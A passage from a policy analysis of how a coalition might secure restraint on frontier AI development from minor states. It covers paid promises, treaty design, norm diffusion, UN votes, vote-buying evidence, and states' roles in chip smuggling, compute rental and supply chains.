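Consider a state with 1 percent odds, which would not try today. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that its odds will rise to 10 percent within five years. By holding back at that point, it would give up an expected prize of $50 billion and save the $20 billion cost of trying, for a net loss of $30 billion. Its restraint would prevent $100 billion of expected harm. If a promise made today has a 50 percent chance of still holding by then, its value to others is:

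chance that odds rise × chance that the promise holds × harm prevented = 0.2 × 0.5 × $100 billion = $10 billion

The table compares buying the promise now with waiting to see whether the odds rise. The figures include $1 billion for negotiating and monitoring each agreement. We assume that a promise bought later always holds, which favors waiting.

| Purchase | Expected cost | Expected harm prevented | Cost per dollar of harm prevented |
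|---|---|---|---|
| Now, from a state that ignores its future odds | $1bn | $10bn | $0.10 |
| Now, from a state that foresees them | $4bn | $10bn | $0.40 |
| Later, at the reservation price | $6.2bn | $20bn | $0.31 |
| Later, if the state gets half the gain | $13.2bn | $20bn | $0.66 |

A government that ignores the future might sign for nothing, making its promise a bargain. A government that sees its odds may rise would ask for $3 billion, which is the $30 billion it would lose if the promise bound it, multiplied by the 10 percent chance of that happening. At that price, buying the promise now costs slightly more per dollar of harm prevented than waiting and paying the reservation price.

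If the state can bargain for half the gain, waiting becomes much more expensive because the payment rises to $65 billion. But a government that expected to get $65 billion later would want $6.5 billion now, and buying early would cost 75 cents per dollar of harm prevented. So an early promise is a bargain mainly when the buyer rates the state's prospects higher than the state's own government does.

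Early offers could succeed fairly often, because a leader who needs money now or expects to leave office soon may care little about what a successor could build. But an offer also draws attention to what the state could build, as American diplomacy drew attention to Ukraine's warheads.

A buyer that waits may also act too late. Builders have finished a frontier data center in about four months, while the United States and Saudi Arabia negotiated for more than a decade. If the buyer completed only half of its late deals in time, waiting would prevent no more harm in the example than buying early. Cheaper training would also help many states at once, so a coalition that waited might have to negotiate with several new entrants at the same time, any of which could hold out.

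### Whether the promise would still hold

The 50 percent in the example is the chance that the state keeps its promise after its odds rise. This is probably lower than the share of all promises that are kept, since many states that sign may never have much reason to leave. The state in the example had nothing to gain from building when it signed, but it has $30 billion to gain by the time the promise matters.

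Most governments will want the right to withdraw from an AI agreement. Finke recommends requiring four months' notice, one more than the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires, so that the remaining members could stay ahead of a newcomer that was building a data center. Roughly 70 percent of the 86 international agreements in a comparison Finke cites require longer notice.

A treaty could leave out the exit clause. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state generally can't withdraw from a treaty without one unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to leave. In rare cases, a state can also withdraw by citing a fundamental change of circumstances, and Finke thinks one might arise if a country outside the agreement gained a realistic chance of overtaking its members. Legal barriers may not matter much to a determined government. North Korea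 has nuclear weapons even though the United Nations does not recognize its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty as legitimate.

The Emirati agreement is harder to leave. Neither side has a general right to withdraw during its 30-year term. If the UAE broke the ban, the United States could stop cooperating and demand its equipment and material back, paying their market value. Unless the two governments agree otherwise, the ban continues after the agreement ends for as long as usable American equipment or material covered by the agreement remains in the country. So the UAE can't wait for the agreement to expire and then enrich uranium while keeping American reactors.

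An AI coalition could lend chips on similar terms, with the promise lasting as long as the state kept them. This would probably be weaker than the nuclear version, because a reactor can run for decades while chips become outdated within a few years, so a government would lose little by returning old ones. The coalition would have to keep replacing them, but in Stafford and Trager's model a leader has no reason to keep offering inducements to a state that cannot compete. The leader has some reason if the state might catch up, but not much if that is unlikely.

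A fixed term avoids disputes about withdrawal. Finke recommends an initial fixed period, during which a new organization would set the conditions for relaxing the limits. But if an early promise lasted five years and the state became able to build in the sixth, the coalition would have paid only for years when the state could not have built anyway. Volpe expects strong resistance from the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, if the United States insists on legally binding pledges to give up enrichment and reprocessing. Looser promises are easier to obtain because they bind states less, which also makes them easier to abandon.

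A new leader may also decide that a predecessor gave up the country's future for too little, although withdrawing from the deal may attract too much attention. The governments offering inducements can change their minds too. As a senator, Marco Rubio wrote a bill with Markey that would have required Saudi Arabia to accept the Additional Protocol and renounce enrichment and reprocessing. As secretary of state, he co-signed the memorandum to the president on an agreement with Saudi Arabia that required neither. A government considering an early deal has to guess what later American administrations will offer its neighbors.

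### Paying many states when few would advance

Most of the states that accepted early payments would never have built frontier AI. The payments may still be worth making, just as it can be sensible to insure a house that will probably never burn down. Paying twenty states like the one in the example would cost $80 billion if they foresaw their prospects. Only about four would become more likely to build frontier AI, but the promises of restraint would prevent $200 billion of expected harm.

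The result changes if the coalition makes the offer to everyone. Suppose 100 states each have a 1 percent chance of reaching 10 percent odds. Their promises would prevent $50 billion of expected harm, but negotiation and monitoring alone would cost $100 billion at the rate in the example. If negotiation and monitoring cost only $100 million per state, the total would fall to $10 billion and the promises would be worth buying at a low price. Early promises from the weakest states therefore make sense only if they cost almost nothing.

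The coalition would have to choose which states deserve more than that by forecasting how they might develop under a halt that nobody has tried. It could rely less on the forecast by fixing a schedule of payments in advance. A state would receive little or nothing at first, and $30 billion if its odds later rose to 10 percent. The coalition would spend large sums only on states that advanced, and those states would have less reason to leave because the payment would cover what they were giving up.

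Such a schedule would need an independent body to judge when a state's odds had risen, because the state would gain by exaggerating them and the coalition by denying them. The state could also refuse the agreed $30 billion and demand more. The coalition would need to put the money in escrow early, or the state would have little reason to wait for it instead of building.

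## Whether many signatures create a norm or legitimacy

A coalition might want promises from 150 minor states even if they never come close to building frontier AI, because a rule that nearly every state accepts could have more authority than a rule among six. People who make this argument often combine three claims. The first is that wide membership makes a rule legitimate, so that governments see it as a law they share rather than terms imposed by the strong. The second is that the many signatories shame or persuade capable states into restraint. The third is that minor states have votes in international bodies, and a coalition may need those votes.

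Each claim can be true without the others. A government can sell its vote without persuading anyone, and 150 governments can consider a rule fair without that influencing the one that breaks it. The claim about pressure on capable states matters most, because only that pressure would reduce the number of states building frontier AI.

### How norms spread

The best-known account of how such pressure works is Finnemore and Sikkink's *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998). A norm is a standard of appropriate behavior for actors with a given identity, such as states. Successful norms go through three stages:

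1. **Emergence.** Campaigners persuade some governments to adopt the standard. Henry Dunant, a Swiss banker, did this for the neutrality of medics and wounded soldiers after seeing the battle of Solferino in 1859.
2. **Cascade.** Once enough states have adopted the norm, others follow quickly, even without demand at home. Their leaders want to fit in with other states, look legitimate to their own citizens and be well thought of.
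3. **Internalization.** Governments stop debating the norm and follow it out of habit.

Women's suffrage followed this pattern, with 20 states adopting it between 1848 and 1930 and about 48 more in the next 20 years. Finnemore and Sikkink observe that a cascade rarely begins before about a third of all states have adopted a norm. Support for a ban on anti-personnel land mines reached that level, 60 states, in May 1997, and by their count 124 states had accepted the treaty by the end of the year.

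The threshold of a third of the UN's members is 65 states, and a coalition could probably buy that many signatures cheaply. But many norms never reach the threshold, and Finnemore and Sikkink say that some of the adopters must also be critical states, meaning those without which the norm would fail to achieve its goal. A state that neither made nor used land mines was not critical to banning them. France and Britain both made mines, and their decision to support the ban in mid-1997 may have helped start the cascade. The ban spread even though the United States refused to join, so a norm doesn't need every critical state.

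### Whether a minor state can be critical

Minor states can't meet this condition by promising restraint, however many of them sign, since they weren't going to build frontier AI anyway.

New Zealand, Australia and Finland adopted women's suffrage first, and the United States and Britain followed 10 to 20 years later. This precedent seems more encouraging, but New Zealand changed who could vote, so other countries could see what happened. A country that could never build frontier AI can't show others that giving it up is tolerable, although France or the United Arab Emirates could.

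Finnemore and Sikkink mention that a state can also be critical because of its moral stature. South Africa's support for the mine ban under Nelson Mandela influenced other governments, especially in Africa, and its history of making mines itself probably helped. A minor state could also be critical because it controls something that AI developers need, but its influence would then come from its ability to withhold that thing.

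A norm might affect plausible entrants more than it affects the leaders. Finnemore and Sikkink expect states that are insecure about their international standing to adopt new norms most eagerly. A Gulf government that wants recognition as a responsible power might respond to a norm that Washington ignores. But the desire for status can also work against restraint. Finnemore and Sikkink cite research by Dana Eyre and Mark Suchman suggesting that developing countries may acquire advanced weapons for prestige, and a national frontier model could have the same appeal.

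The content of the norm matters too. Campaigns do best when they concern bodily harm to innocent people and the chain from cause to effect is short, as when a land mine maims a child. The link between a training run and a possible catastrophe years later is less direct, and experts disagree about how likely the catastrophe is. Restraint on frontier AI may therefore be harder to turn into a norm than limits on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human control.

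### A nuclear ban without nuclear powers

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons comes close to testing what a norm can do without critical states. It bans nuclear weapons for all its members, but no nuclear-armed state has joined. It could enter into force once any 50 states had ratified it, and it did so in January 2021.

By October 10, 2025, the treaty had 74 parties and 95 signatories, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). The parties made up 38 percent of the UN's membership, above the one-third threshold. That December, the Assembly voted 119 to 45, with 12 abstentions, to call on all other states to join.

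Members of the nuclear weapons ban treaty held their first review conference in New York in late 2026. Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026) reports that they adopted a political declaration and nine decisions by consensus, and agreed to set up a mechanism to help victims of nuclear use and testing. They did not settle how to fund it long term. Consensus was probably easier because no state with nuclear weapons was a member.

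Supporters can fairly reply that five years is a short time, since women's suffrage took more than 80 years to reach its tipping point. A norm can also exist before it changes what states do. Finnemore and Sikkink point out that the United States felt obliged to explain why it still needed land mines in South Korea, which suggests that it recognized a norm against them. But an AI coalition may not have decades to wait for a norm to restrain states.

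The older Non-Proliferation Treaty, which almost every state has joined, hasn't given its members much power to shame the nuclear states either. Its Article VI requires all parties to pursue disarmament negotiations in good faith. In *Nuclear future*, Gustavsson argues that nuclear powers can seriously violate this article without consequences, and that they are updating their arsenals instead of disarming. The number of deployed warheads has fallen by more than four-fifths since the height of the Cold War, but Gustavsson notes that these cuts happen at the whim of the superpowers and that other countries have no place in the negotiations.

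### A test ban that never took effect

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has a much stricter condition for entry into force. It lists 44 states that had nuclear power or research reactors and took part in the negotiations, and all of them must ratify. At the end of 2025, nine still hadn't: China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United States. Russia ratified in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in 2023, citing the American failure to ratify.

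Nuclear testing nearly stopped anyway. States carried out more than 2,000 tests between 1945 and 1996. From the treaty's signing to the end of 2025, only India, Pakistan and North Korea announced tests. India and Pakistan have never signed the treaty, but they declared moratoriums after their 1998 tests and kept to them.

The treaty doesn't explain all of the decline in testing, because several of the largest testers stopped before it existed. The Soviet Union held its last test in 1990, Britain in 1991 and the United States in 1992. France and China stopped in 1996, the year they signed. Like many members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, these governments had made their decision before they signed.

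The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty may have helped the halt in nuclear testing last. Its monitoring stations operate even though it isn't in force, so a government considering a test has to expect that others will detect it. That government would also be breaking a practice that the other major powers follow. Those powers created the practice by stopping their own tests, and ratification by a country without a nuclear program probably added little.

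### Land mines and states outside the ban

The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty provides better evidence that a norm can influence states that reject it. It entered into force in 1999 after 40 ratifications, without the United States, Russia, China or India. In *Norms Without the Great Powers* (2015), Adam Bower argues that the treaty still changed what non-members considered acceptable. The United States, for example, announced in 2014 that it would give up anti-personnel mines everywhere except the Korean Peninsula.

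Part of the change came before the treaty, when the United States suspended exports of these mines in 1992. The later restraint was also easy to reverse. The Trump administration lifted the 2014 limits in 2020. President Biden restored them in 2022 but approved sending mines to Ukraine in 2024. The norm seems to have influenced American policy mainly when the government had little need for the weapon.

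Wide support for the treaty banning anti-personnel mines did not keep some members from leaving once they thought they might need mines to defend themselves. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, which all border Russia, began withdrawing in 2025. That December, the UN General Assembly still endorsed the treaty by 159 votes to 1, with 19 abstentions. Russia cast the only vote against.

A norm against land mines can also do much good without universal support, because every country that gives up mines spares some people. The mine ban could therefore largely succeed without the United States, but an AI agreement could not, because it faces a weakest-link problem.

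### What entry rules buy

A treaty's entry-into-force condition determines which states can delay it. Any 50 states could bring the nuclear ban into force, so it took effect quickly and no state had a veto, but it bound only states that had no nuclear weapons. The test ban requires ratification by 44 listed states. This protects each capable state from being bound while a rival remains free, but it also gives each of the 44 a veto.

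Fifty signatures on an AI agreement would be easy to collect but would mean little, because fifty average UN members, excluding the United States and China, would together have less than 5 percent of the world's AI computing power.

A treaty can also combine a count with a measure of importance. The Paris climate agreement required ratification by 55 parties that together produced at least 55 percent of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. An AI treaty could use computing power in the same way. On Epoch AI's estimate of 72 percent in the United States, 10 percent in China and 18 percent elsewhere, different thresholds would give different states a veto:

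| Share of computing power required | Could it enter into force without the US? | Could it enter into force without China? |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | Yes, if China and almost everyone else joined | Yes |
| 55% | No | Yes |
| 85% | No | Yes, if most other computing power was covered |
| 95% | No | No |

A threshold of 95 percent would also let minor states stay out without delaying the treaty, as long as they had less than 5 percent in total. But it would give China a veto with only 10 percent, and it could leave out a plausible entrant that has few chips. A coalition could instead name the plausible entrants, but it would then have to say publicly which states it considers dangerous, and any named state could delay the agreement to demand more.

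A sensible compromise might be to bring the treaty into force in stages. Reporting rules could begin after 50 ratifications, while limits on training would wait until the named states had ratified. Minor states would then help set up the inspection system, but their ratifications alone couldn't create the impression that frontier development had stopped.

### How states have voted on AI

UN votes give some idea of which states would support an AI norm, although none of the resolutions below would limit frontier AI, and resolutions of this kind do not bind states. The General Assembly held the first three votes in December 2025, and the United Nations names every state that voted against the resolutions. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) describes the last, a committee vote in November 2026.

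| Subject | For | Against | Abstained | Opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | 164 | 6 | 7 | Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
| AI in the military | 167 | 5 | 5 | Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
| AI in nuclear command systems | 118 | 9 | 44 | Argentina, Burundi, Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United Kingdom, United States |
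| Non-military AI governance | 79 | 57 | 47 | Japan, Norway, Paraguay, Switzerland and others |

Opposition to the military resolutions came disproportionately from states that stood to lose from them. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, and six of them were among the nine states that opposed the resolution on nuclear command. France and Britain opposed that resolution but neither voted against the other two nor abstained on them. They seem to have objected when a rule affected weapons they already had.

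A vote against a resolution doesn't always mean opposition to its content. The United States, Britain and France voted against the resolution demanding that humans keep control of nuclear command systems, though they had made a similar commitment in 2022. Capable states may reject a rule from a majority of outsiders even when they have already written and accepted nearly the same rule themselves.

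Capability also doesn't explain every vote. Burundi, which has no advanced AI industry to protect, opposed all three military resolutions. China abstained on autonomous weapons but neither opposed nor abstained on military AI. The vote on non-military governance followed political blocs more closely, because Russia had introduced the draft. The United States and the European Union objected to it, and Canada, also speaking for Australia and New Zealand, said its concerns were mainly procedural. A coalition can't assume that minor states will vote together or that their votes reflect a view about AI.

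The autonomous weapons votes also show how little a total can tell us about which states support a resolution. According to *Large majority against killer robots* (2023), a General Assembly committee approved the first resolution on autonomous weapons by 164 votes to 5, with the United States in favor and China, Israel and Iran among the eight abstaining. The committee vote in favor was 161 in 2024 and 156 in November 2025, as the campaign group Stop Killer Robots reports in *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024) and *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). When the full Assembly voted that December, 164 states were in favor, the same number as in the 2023 committee vote, even though the resolution had lost its most important supporter, the United States, which voted against it.

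The leading developers are not among the most active supporters. Stop Killer Robots lists 31 states behind the 2025 resolution, including Kiribati, San Marino, Tonga and Vanuatu. None of the four plausible entrants named earlier (France, Canada, the UAE and Saudi Arabia) is on the list, and Saudi Arabia abstained in December.

This support has not yet produced binding rules. Before a conference in Geneva in November 2026, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations on autonomous weapons. The conference met under a weapons convention whose 128 members decide by consensus, so any member could block the proposal. The Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that members agreed only to two more years of discussion, and that activists blamed Russia and the United States in particular.

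The supporters could write their own treaty without the objectors, as campaigners for the mine ban did after talks under the same convention disappointed them. They would have a treaty sooner, but it would initially cover few of the states with the most advanced weapons.

### Calls to limit superintelligence

Governments are paying more attention to AI. In September 2026, 128 of the 194 delegations that spoke in the General Assembly's annual debate mentioned it, compared with five delegations four years earlier. According to Xinhua's *UN General Assembly concludes general debate* (2026), the Assembly's president said that more delegations raised AI than climate change or human rights. Many speakers treated AI as a question of governance, but they also wanted it to improve public services and speed up development, so delegations that mentioned AI were not necessarily supporting restraint.

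Some leaders went further. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, a statement from the campaign group Future of Life Institute, Aguirre (2026) welcomed calls for pacing and coordination but said the urgency of the situation required practical solutions. The headline of Euronews' *Leaders push for AI safeguards as Trump touts 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) indicates that the American president was promoting the technology at the same meeting.

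Private groups have made more specific demands. AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), backed by three organizations, urges governments to limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better ones. A year earlier, campaigners used the General Assembly to launch a Global Call for AI Red Lines. In Finnemore and Sikkink's terms, these groups are trying to start a norm, and they still need governments to adopt it. Support from a few states that lead in AI, or nearly do, would be better evidence of the norm's prospects than another hundred signatures from states with no frontier projects.

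### What votes have cost

A minor state's vote can help a coalition even if its support persuades no one. When an international body decides by majority, that vote counts as much as France's. Governments appear to have paid for such votes before.

The best-known study is Ilyana Kuziemko and Eric Werker's *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?* (2006). Ten of the Security Council's 15 members serve two-year terms. Kuziemko and Werker compared the aid developing countries received while on the council with what they received at other times. American aid rose by 59 percent during a term, and UN aid rose by 8 percent.

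For a typical developing country, the increase in American aid was about $16 million a year, or about $45 million in years when the council dealt with important events. Aid rose when a country joined and fell back after it left, so the increase is less likely to reflect a lasting friendship or need. The study shows that holding a seat brought countries more aid, but not that the aid changed any particular vote.

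The International Whaling Commission agreed in 1982 to stop commercial whaling. Japan wanted to resume it, and small Caribbean, African and Pacific states that received Japanese aid later joined the commission and often voted with Japan. A Japanese fisheries official said in 2001 that aid was one of the tools his country used to win support. *Foreign Aid and Voting Behavior in an International Organization* (Jonathan Strand and John Tuman, 2012) found a statistical link between Japanese aid and votes in the commission. The link doesn't prove that Japan bought votes, because countries that depend on fishing might want fisheries aid and also agree with Japan about whales.

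In 2006, after Japan had spent years recruiting allies to the International Whaling Commission, its side won a vote, 33 to 32, on a declaration that the whaling ban was no longer necessary. But ending the ban required three-quarters of the votes, so it stayed in place. Japan left the commission in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters.

The value of a vote therefore depends on the body's rules. Votes in the Security Council can be valuable because the council can impose binding sanctions, but the United States and China can each veto those sanctions. In the Geneva weapons talks, extra votes are worth almost nothing because a single objection can block a decision. An AI agency that admitted inspectors or set training limits by majority would make minor states' votes much more valuable, and rivals would have a reason to bid for them. The coalition could avoid this by requiring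 both a majority of all members and a majority of states with large AI industries.

The running example gives a rough limit on what signatures might be worth as a source of pressure. Restraint by the state with 30 percent odds prevents $300 billion of expected harm. If 150 signatures made that state one percentage point more likely to hold back, they would be worth $3 billion, or $20 million each. At $16 million a year per state, the coalition's spending would exceed that before the end of the second year. The treaties above give little reason to expect even a one-point effect unless some critical states sign too.

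If there is a tipping point, the coalition should spend its money on the states that sign before it, since others would then sign without payment. But payments for the first 65 signatures would be public, so later states might wait for the same offer instead of signing for free.

### Whether paid support is legitimate

A purchased vote counts as much as any other, but it is weaker evidence that a rule deserves to be obeyed. Other governments can see who received money and will discount their support. Critics of Japan's aid did this in 2006, when 33 votes did little to convince them that whaling was acceptable.

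Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) similarly warn in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* that offers to share the benefits of AI can become a form of rivalry between the United States and China, much like foreign aid, and leave recipients dependent on one side. They point out that benefit-sharing in global health and outer space has rarely reduced inequalities of power. If minor states joined an AI agreement because they depended on American models, China would have an easy reason to dismiss their signatures.

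Paying states to join a treaty doesn't always make it less legitimate. Since the early 1990s, rich countries have paid poorer ones to replace chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and few people think this makes the Montreal Protocol less legitimate. The money covers the cost of doing what the treaty requires. Minor states would have few such costs under an AI agreement. A large payment to one of them would look much more like a fee for its signature, so its support would be less convincing than that of a paid state with more to give up.

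Support is more convincing when the supporter risks or gives up something for it. In 2020, the United States urged members of the treaty banning nuclear weapons to withdraw, and none did. No state has disarmed because of their signatures, but nobody can plausibly say that a nuclear power bought their support.

Who has to follow the rule probably matters as much as who was paid. If the leading states kept building while everyone else promised not to, minor states might sign but still resent the arrangement, as Argentina resented the nuclear treaty. The halt that Scher and colleagues propose would have a stronger claim to legitimacy because it would also bind the United States and China. Approval from 150 minor states could then help answer the charge that two rivals had made a private deal to keep others out, and might make governments more willing to admit inspectors.

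Some minor states have indicated what they want, and it isn't expensive. In the November 2026 debate on AI governance, Cuba asked for a meaningful role for developing countries in setting the rules. EconoTimes reports that Zambia abstained because nobody had secured the money for poorer countries to take part properly in the UN's next global dialogue on AI. If a coalition spent $1 million a year per country on technical advisers and travel, supporting 150 delegations would cost $150 million a year. To avoid buying their approval, it would also have to fund governments that voted against it.

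## What minor states can do besides not building

A minor state may have more to offer a coalition than its restraint and its vote. Chips may pass through its ports on their way to a forbidden buyer, a foreign company may train a model in its data centers, and its factories may make something essential to chip plants. A state's coalition value is what its membership contributes apart from its own decision not to build, and it could be large for a few minor states.

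### Factories for someone else's bomb

Abdul Qadeer Khan, who led Pakistan's uranium enrichment program, sold enrichment technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. He relied partly on companies in countries with no nuclear weapons program. A Malaysian engineering company made parts for Libya's centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium. The company later said it had thought the parts were for the oil and gas industry. A trading business in Dubai forwarded them, and workshops in Turkey and South Africa supplied other equipment.

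In October 2003, American and British intelligence traced some of the Malaysian parts to the BBC China, a German-owned ship that flew the flag of Antigua and Barbuda. The owner sent the ship to Italy at the German government's request, and officials there removed the parts. Two months later Libya, which was already negotiating with the United States and Britain, announced that it would give up its weapons program.

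Malaysia, Turkey, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates all belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and weren't building a bomb. Their restraint did nothing to stop A. Q. Khan's nuclear smuggling network, but stricter export checks might have.

The United States then sought help from countries that register many foreign-owned ships, as part of the Proliferation Security Initiative, which President Bush had started in 2003 to stop shipments of weapons and their parts. Liberia and Panama signed ship-boarding agreements in 2004, and nine other states followed, including landlocked Mongolia. If the United States suspects a ship, it asks the flag state for permission to board. Under the Liberian agreement, it may board if Liberia doesn't answer within two hours. The 11 partners register more than half of the world's merchant fleet by carrying capacity, and Liberia, Panama and the Marshall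 Islands account for most of that.

A state's permission to board a ship doesn't guarantee a search. In 2011, Belize agreed to let the US Navy board a ship that American officials suspected of carrying missile technology from North Korea to Myanmar. The captain refused to let the sailors on, and they did not force their way aboard, but the ship turned back.

AI chips are light and valuable enough to travel by air, so boarding ships would not catch many of them. Panama's advance consent to ship searches is a more useful precedent. Panama could contribute to nonproliferation without a navy or a nuclear industry because it had legal authority over ships that the United States wanted to search. A country with data centers has similar authority over what happens inside them.

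### Renting computing power to foreign companies

Southeast Asia has no leading AI developer, but it already helps other countries' developers. American and Chinese technology companies have pledged to invest billions of dollars there because they want land, electricity and new customers, according to Wen's *US chip curbs put South-east Asia’s data centre ambitions to the test* (2026). *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) puts large American cloud companies' investment in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand at more than $21 billion. Caixin's *China Tech Firms Drive AI Data Center Boom in Southeast Asia* (2026) reports that Chinese data center operators are expanding in the same three countries.

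Chinese companies can't legally buy Nvidia's best chips, but when Tan wrote in May 2026, they could legally rent them abroad. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data center. Tencent signed a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese cloud company for access to 15,000. Semafor's *China tech giants move AI training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025) reports that Alibaba and ByteDance were training models in Southeast Asia. The total is uncertain. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* notes that American licenses reportedly limited each Chinese customer to 75,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips, while rentals had no such limit.

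Tan considers INF Tech's 2,300 chips enough to adjust a frontier model but far too few to train a new one. The draft treaty from Scher and colleagues sets a ceiling of 10^24 operations, which these chips would reach in roughly two to five days at half their rated speed, depending on the number format. Tencent's 15,000 chips could perform a hundred times as many operations in five to ten weeks. Renting a cluster of this size would not put a company at the frontier, because a developer also needs computing power for experiments and customers. But a country could host a serious violation of the treaty without having any AI researchers of its own.

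In November 2026, the United States restricted these rentals. Foreign data centers that serve companies from China, Russia, Iran or Cuba must now identify their users, according to the Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). Garcia Herrero (2026) explains in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* that a data center anywhere now needs a license to serve companies headquartered in China, and that the threshold is low enough to cover almost any AI data center. Selling advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil also requires a license unless the buyer is headquartered in the United States.

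It is too early to tell how well the rule works. Tan expected any control on rentals to face practical difficulties. Renters can use shell companies, disguise their location, or split a training run across several data centers. The American export control agency already struggles to check physical shipments. A host government could enforce such a rule more easily, because it can demand company records and enter buildings on its own territory. But it has less reason to do so, since it would lose revenue and might resent American authority over its data centers.

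A host country can also lose data center business to another. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy 2026) includes an estimate, made with Teddy Tawil, that opening a 100-megawatt American data center a year late would cost its owner more than $500 million, over 5 percent of the center's total value. A one-year delay would drop the United States from first to fifth in the paper's ranking of locations, behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India. If India built a year faster, it would rise from fifth to second. Inspection rules that slowed construction could therefore send developers to a country without them.

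The next host could even be the United States. Tan notes that the law at the time also let Chinese companies rent chips in American data centers, and that closing only the foreign route would encourage them to do so. A coalition that paid Malaysia to turn away these customers would gain little if they rented chips in the United States instead.

### Passing on restricted chips

Inspectors can find a rented chip but lose track of a smuggled one. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) lists alleged diversions to China equivalent to about 282,000 of Nvidia's H100s, nearly 90 percent of which come from two cases. In the larger one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of selling $2.5 billion in servers to a company that sent most of them on to China. In the other, Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia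 counted the equivalent of only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites.

These are allegations, and Epoch AI cautions that some of the chips may never have reached China. The Associated Press reports that Singapore has investigated Megaspeed for possible false declarations and that Malaysia is checking whether chips left the country. In May 2026, American authorities also publicly named a Bangkok company with ties to Thailand's national AI program as an alleged participant in diverting billions of dollars' worth of servers, according to Fulcrum's *The US-China AI Chip War*.

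Smaller purchases are much harder to catch and matter less. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million in about half a year. A coalition would do better to focus on the few companies that order chips by the tens of thousands. Prosecutors in the Supermicro case say the intermediary had no room to store or use most of the servers it ordered. An inspector could have discovered this by asking to see the data center.

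Occasional seizures would probably not stop smuggling. Smuggled servers can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. If a smuggler risked only the cost of the goods, customs would have to seize a third of shipments to make smuggling unprofitable at the lower markup, and half at the higher one. Epoch AI's median guess is that journalists and authorities eventually detect about a quarter of the diverted computing power, often after it has left. Fines and prison sentences would deter smugglers more, but only in countries willing to prosecute.

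Malaysia passed a Strategic Trade Act in 2010, seven years after Malaysian-made centrifuge parts were found on the ship BBC China. In 2025, it used the act's catch-all provision to control onward shipments of American AI chips. Baker Botts, an American law firm, sees this partly as an effort to avoid a reputation as a transshipment hub. Malaysia adopted these controls without a payment from an AI coalition, so paying for the rules alone would now change little, though paying for staff to enforce them might change more.

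Customs officers can't stop every way around chip restrictions. In March 2025, Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of training data, planning to build AI models on servers there and take the models home, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized by Fortune (2025). Baker Botts says the drives held 80 terabytes. The restricted chips never crossed a border, so only someone checking what the servers were doing could have noticed.

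### Taking in companies that leave

Companies can move more easily than data centers. Chinese AI companies bought advanced chips through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia, according to Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole that allowed Chinese-owned subsidiaries located outside China to buy*. The US export-control agency confirms that these sales need a license if the buyer's headquarters or ultimate parent company is in China or another country under a US arms embargo (BIS, 2026).

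A rule that applies to companies based on where they are headquartered gives them a reason to move their headquarters. Manus, a Chinese start-up that makes AI agents, moved its base to Singapore in 2025, though it had commercial reasons to go. No frontier developer has clearly moved to escape safety rules yet, but few such rules exist. An agreement that shut down laboratories in the strongest states would give their owners and researchers a much stronger reason to leave than export controls have.

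The territorial part of a minor state's promise would then start to matter. To keep it, a government would have to refuse permits to a company that offered jobs, investment and perhaps a share of the profits, which would be hard for a poor country. Inspectors also could not easily recognize every violation, since a research group of 50 people might register as a software company and rent its chips elsewhere. The host could watch for large power connections, but the states the researchers had left would probably notice their absence sooner.

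### Materials and equipment

A few small or medium-sized countries control supplies that no developer can easily replace. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, by Haydn Belfield, counts between 6 and 59 manufacturers for each of the dual-use goods covered by nuclear export controls. Many steps in making AI chips have only one manufacturer. The companies involved are concentrated in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea.

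The Dutch government can decide where ASML's lithography machines go, even if no Dutch company ever trains a frontier model. American senators have proposed compelling the Netherlands and Japan to match American limits on exports to Chinese chipmakers, which shows how much the American limits depend on other governments.

Raw materials usually give a country less power than chipmaking equipment does. Ukraine produced around half of the world's chip-grade neon until its two main producers shut down after Russia invaded in 2022. Chipmakers kept their factories running by using stockpiles and other suppliers. Another company can learn to purify neon much sooner than it can learn to build ASML's machines.

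Controlling supplies also requires cooperation from fewer countries than controlling sites. A developer can build in any willing country, so agreements with nine out of ten possible hosts may achieve little. But a chipmaker needs every essential machine, so one supplier can stop it by refusing to sell. The coalition should therefore secure the cooperation of the Netherlands before pursuing the tenth host. However, export limits don't remove chips already sold, and they encourage countries such as China to develop their own suppliers.

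### Certification and trade limits

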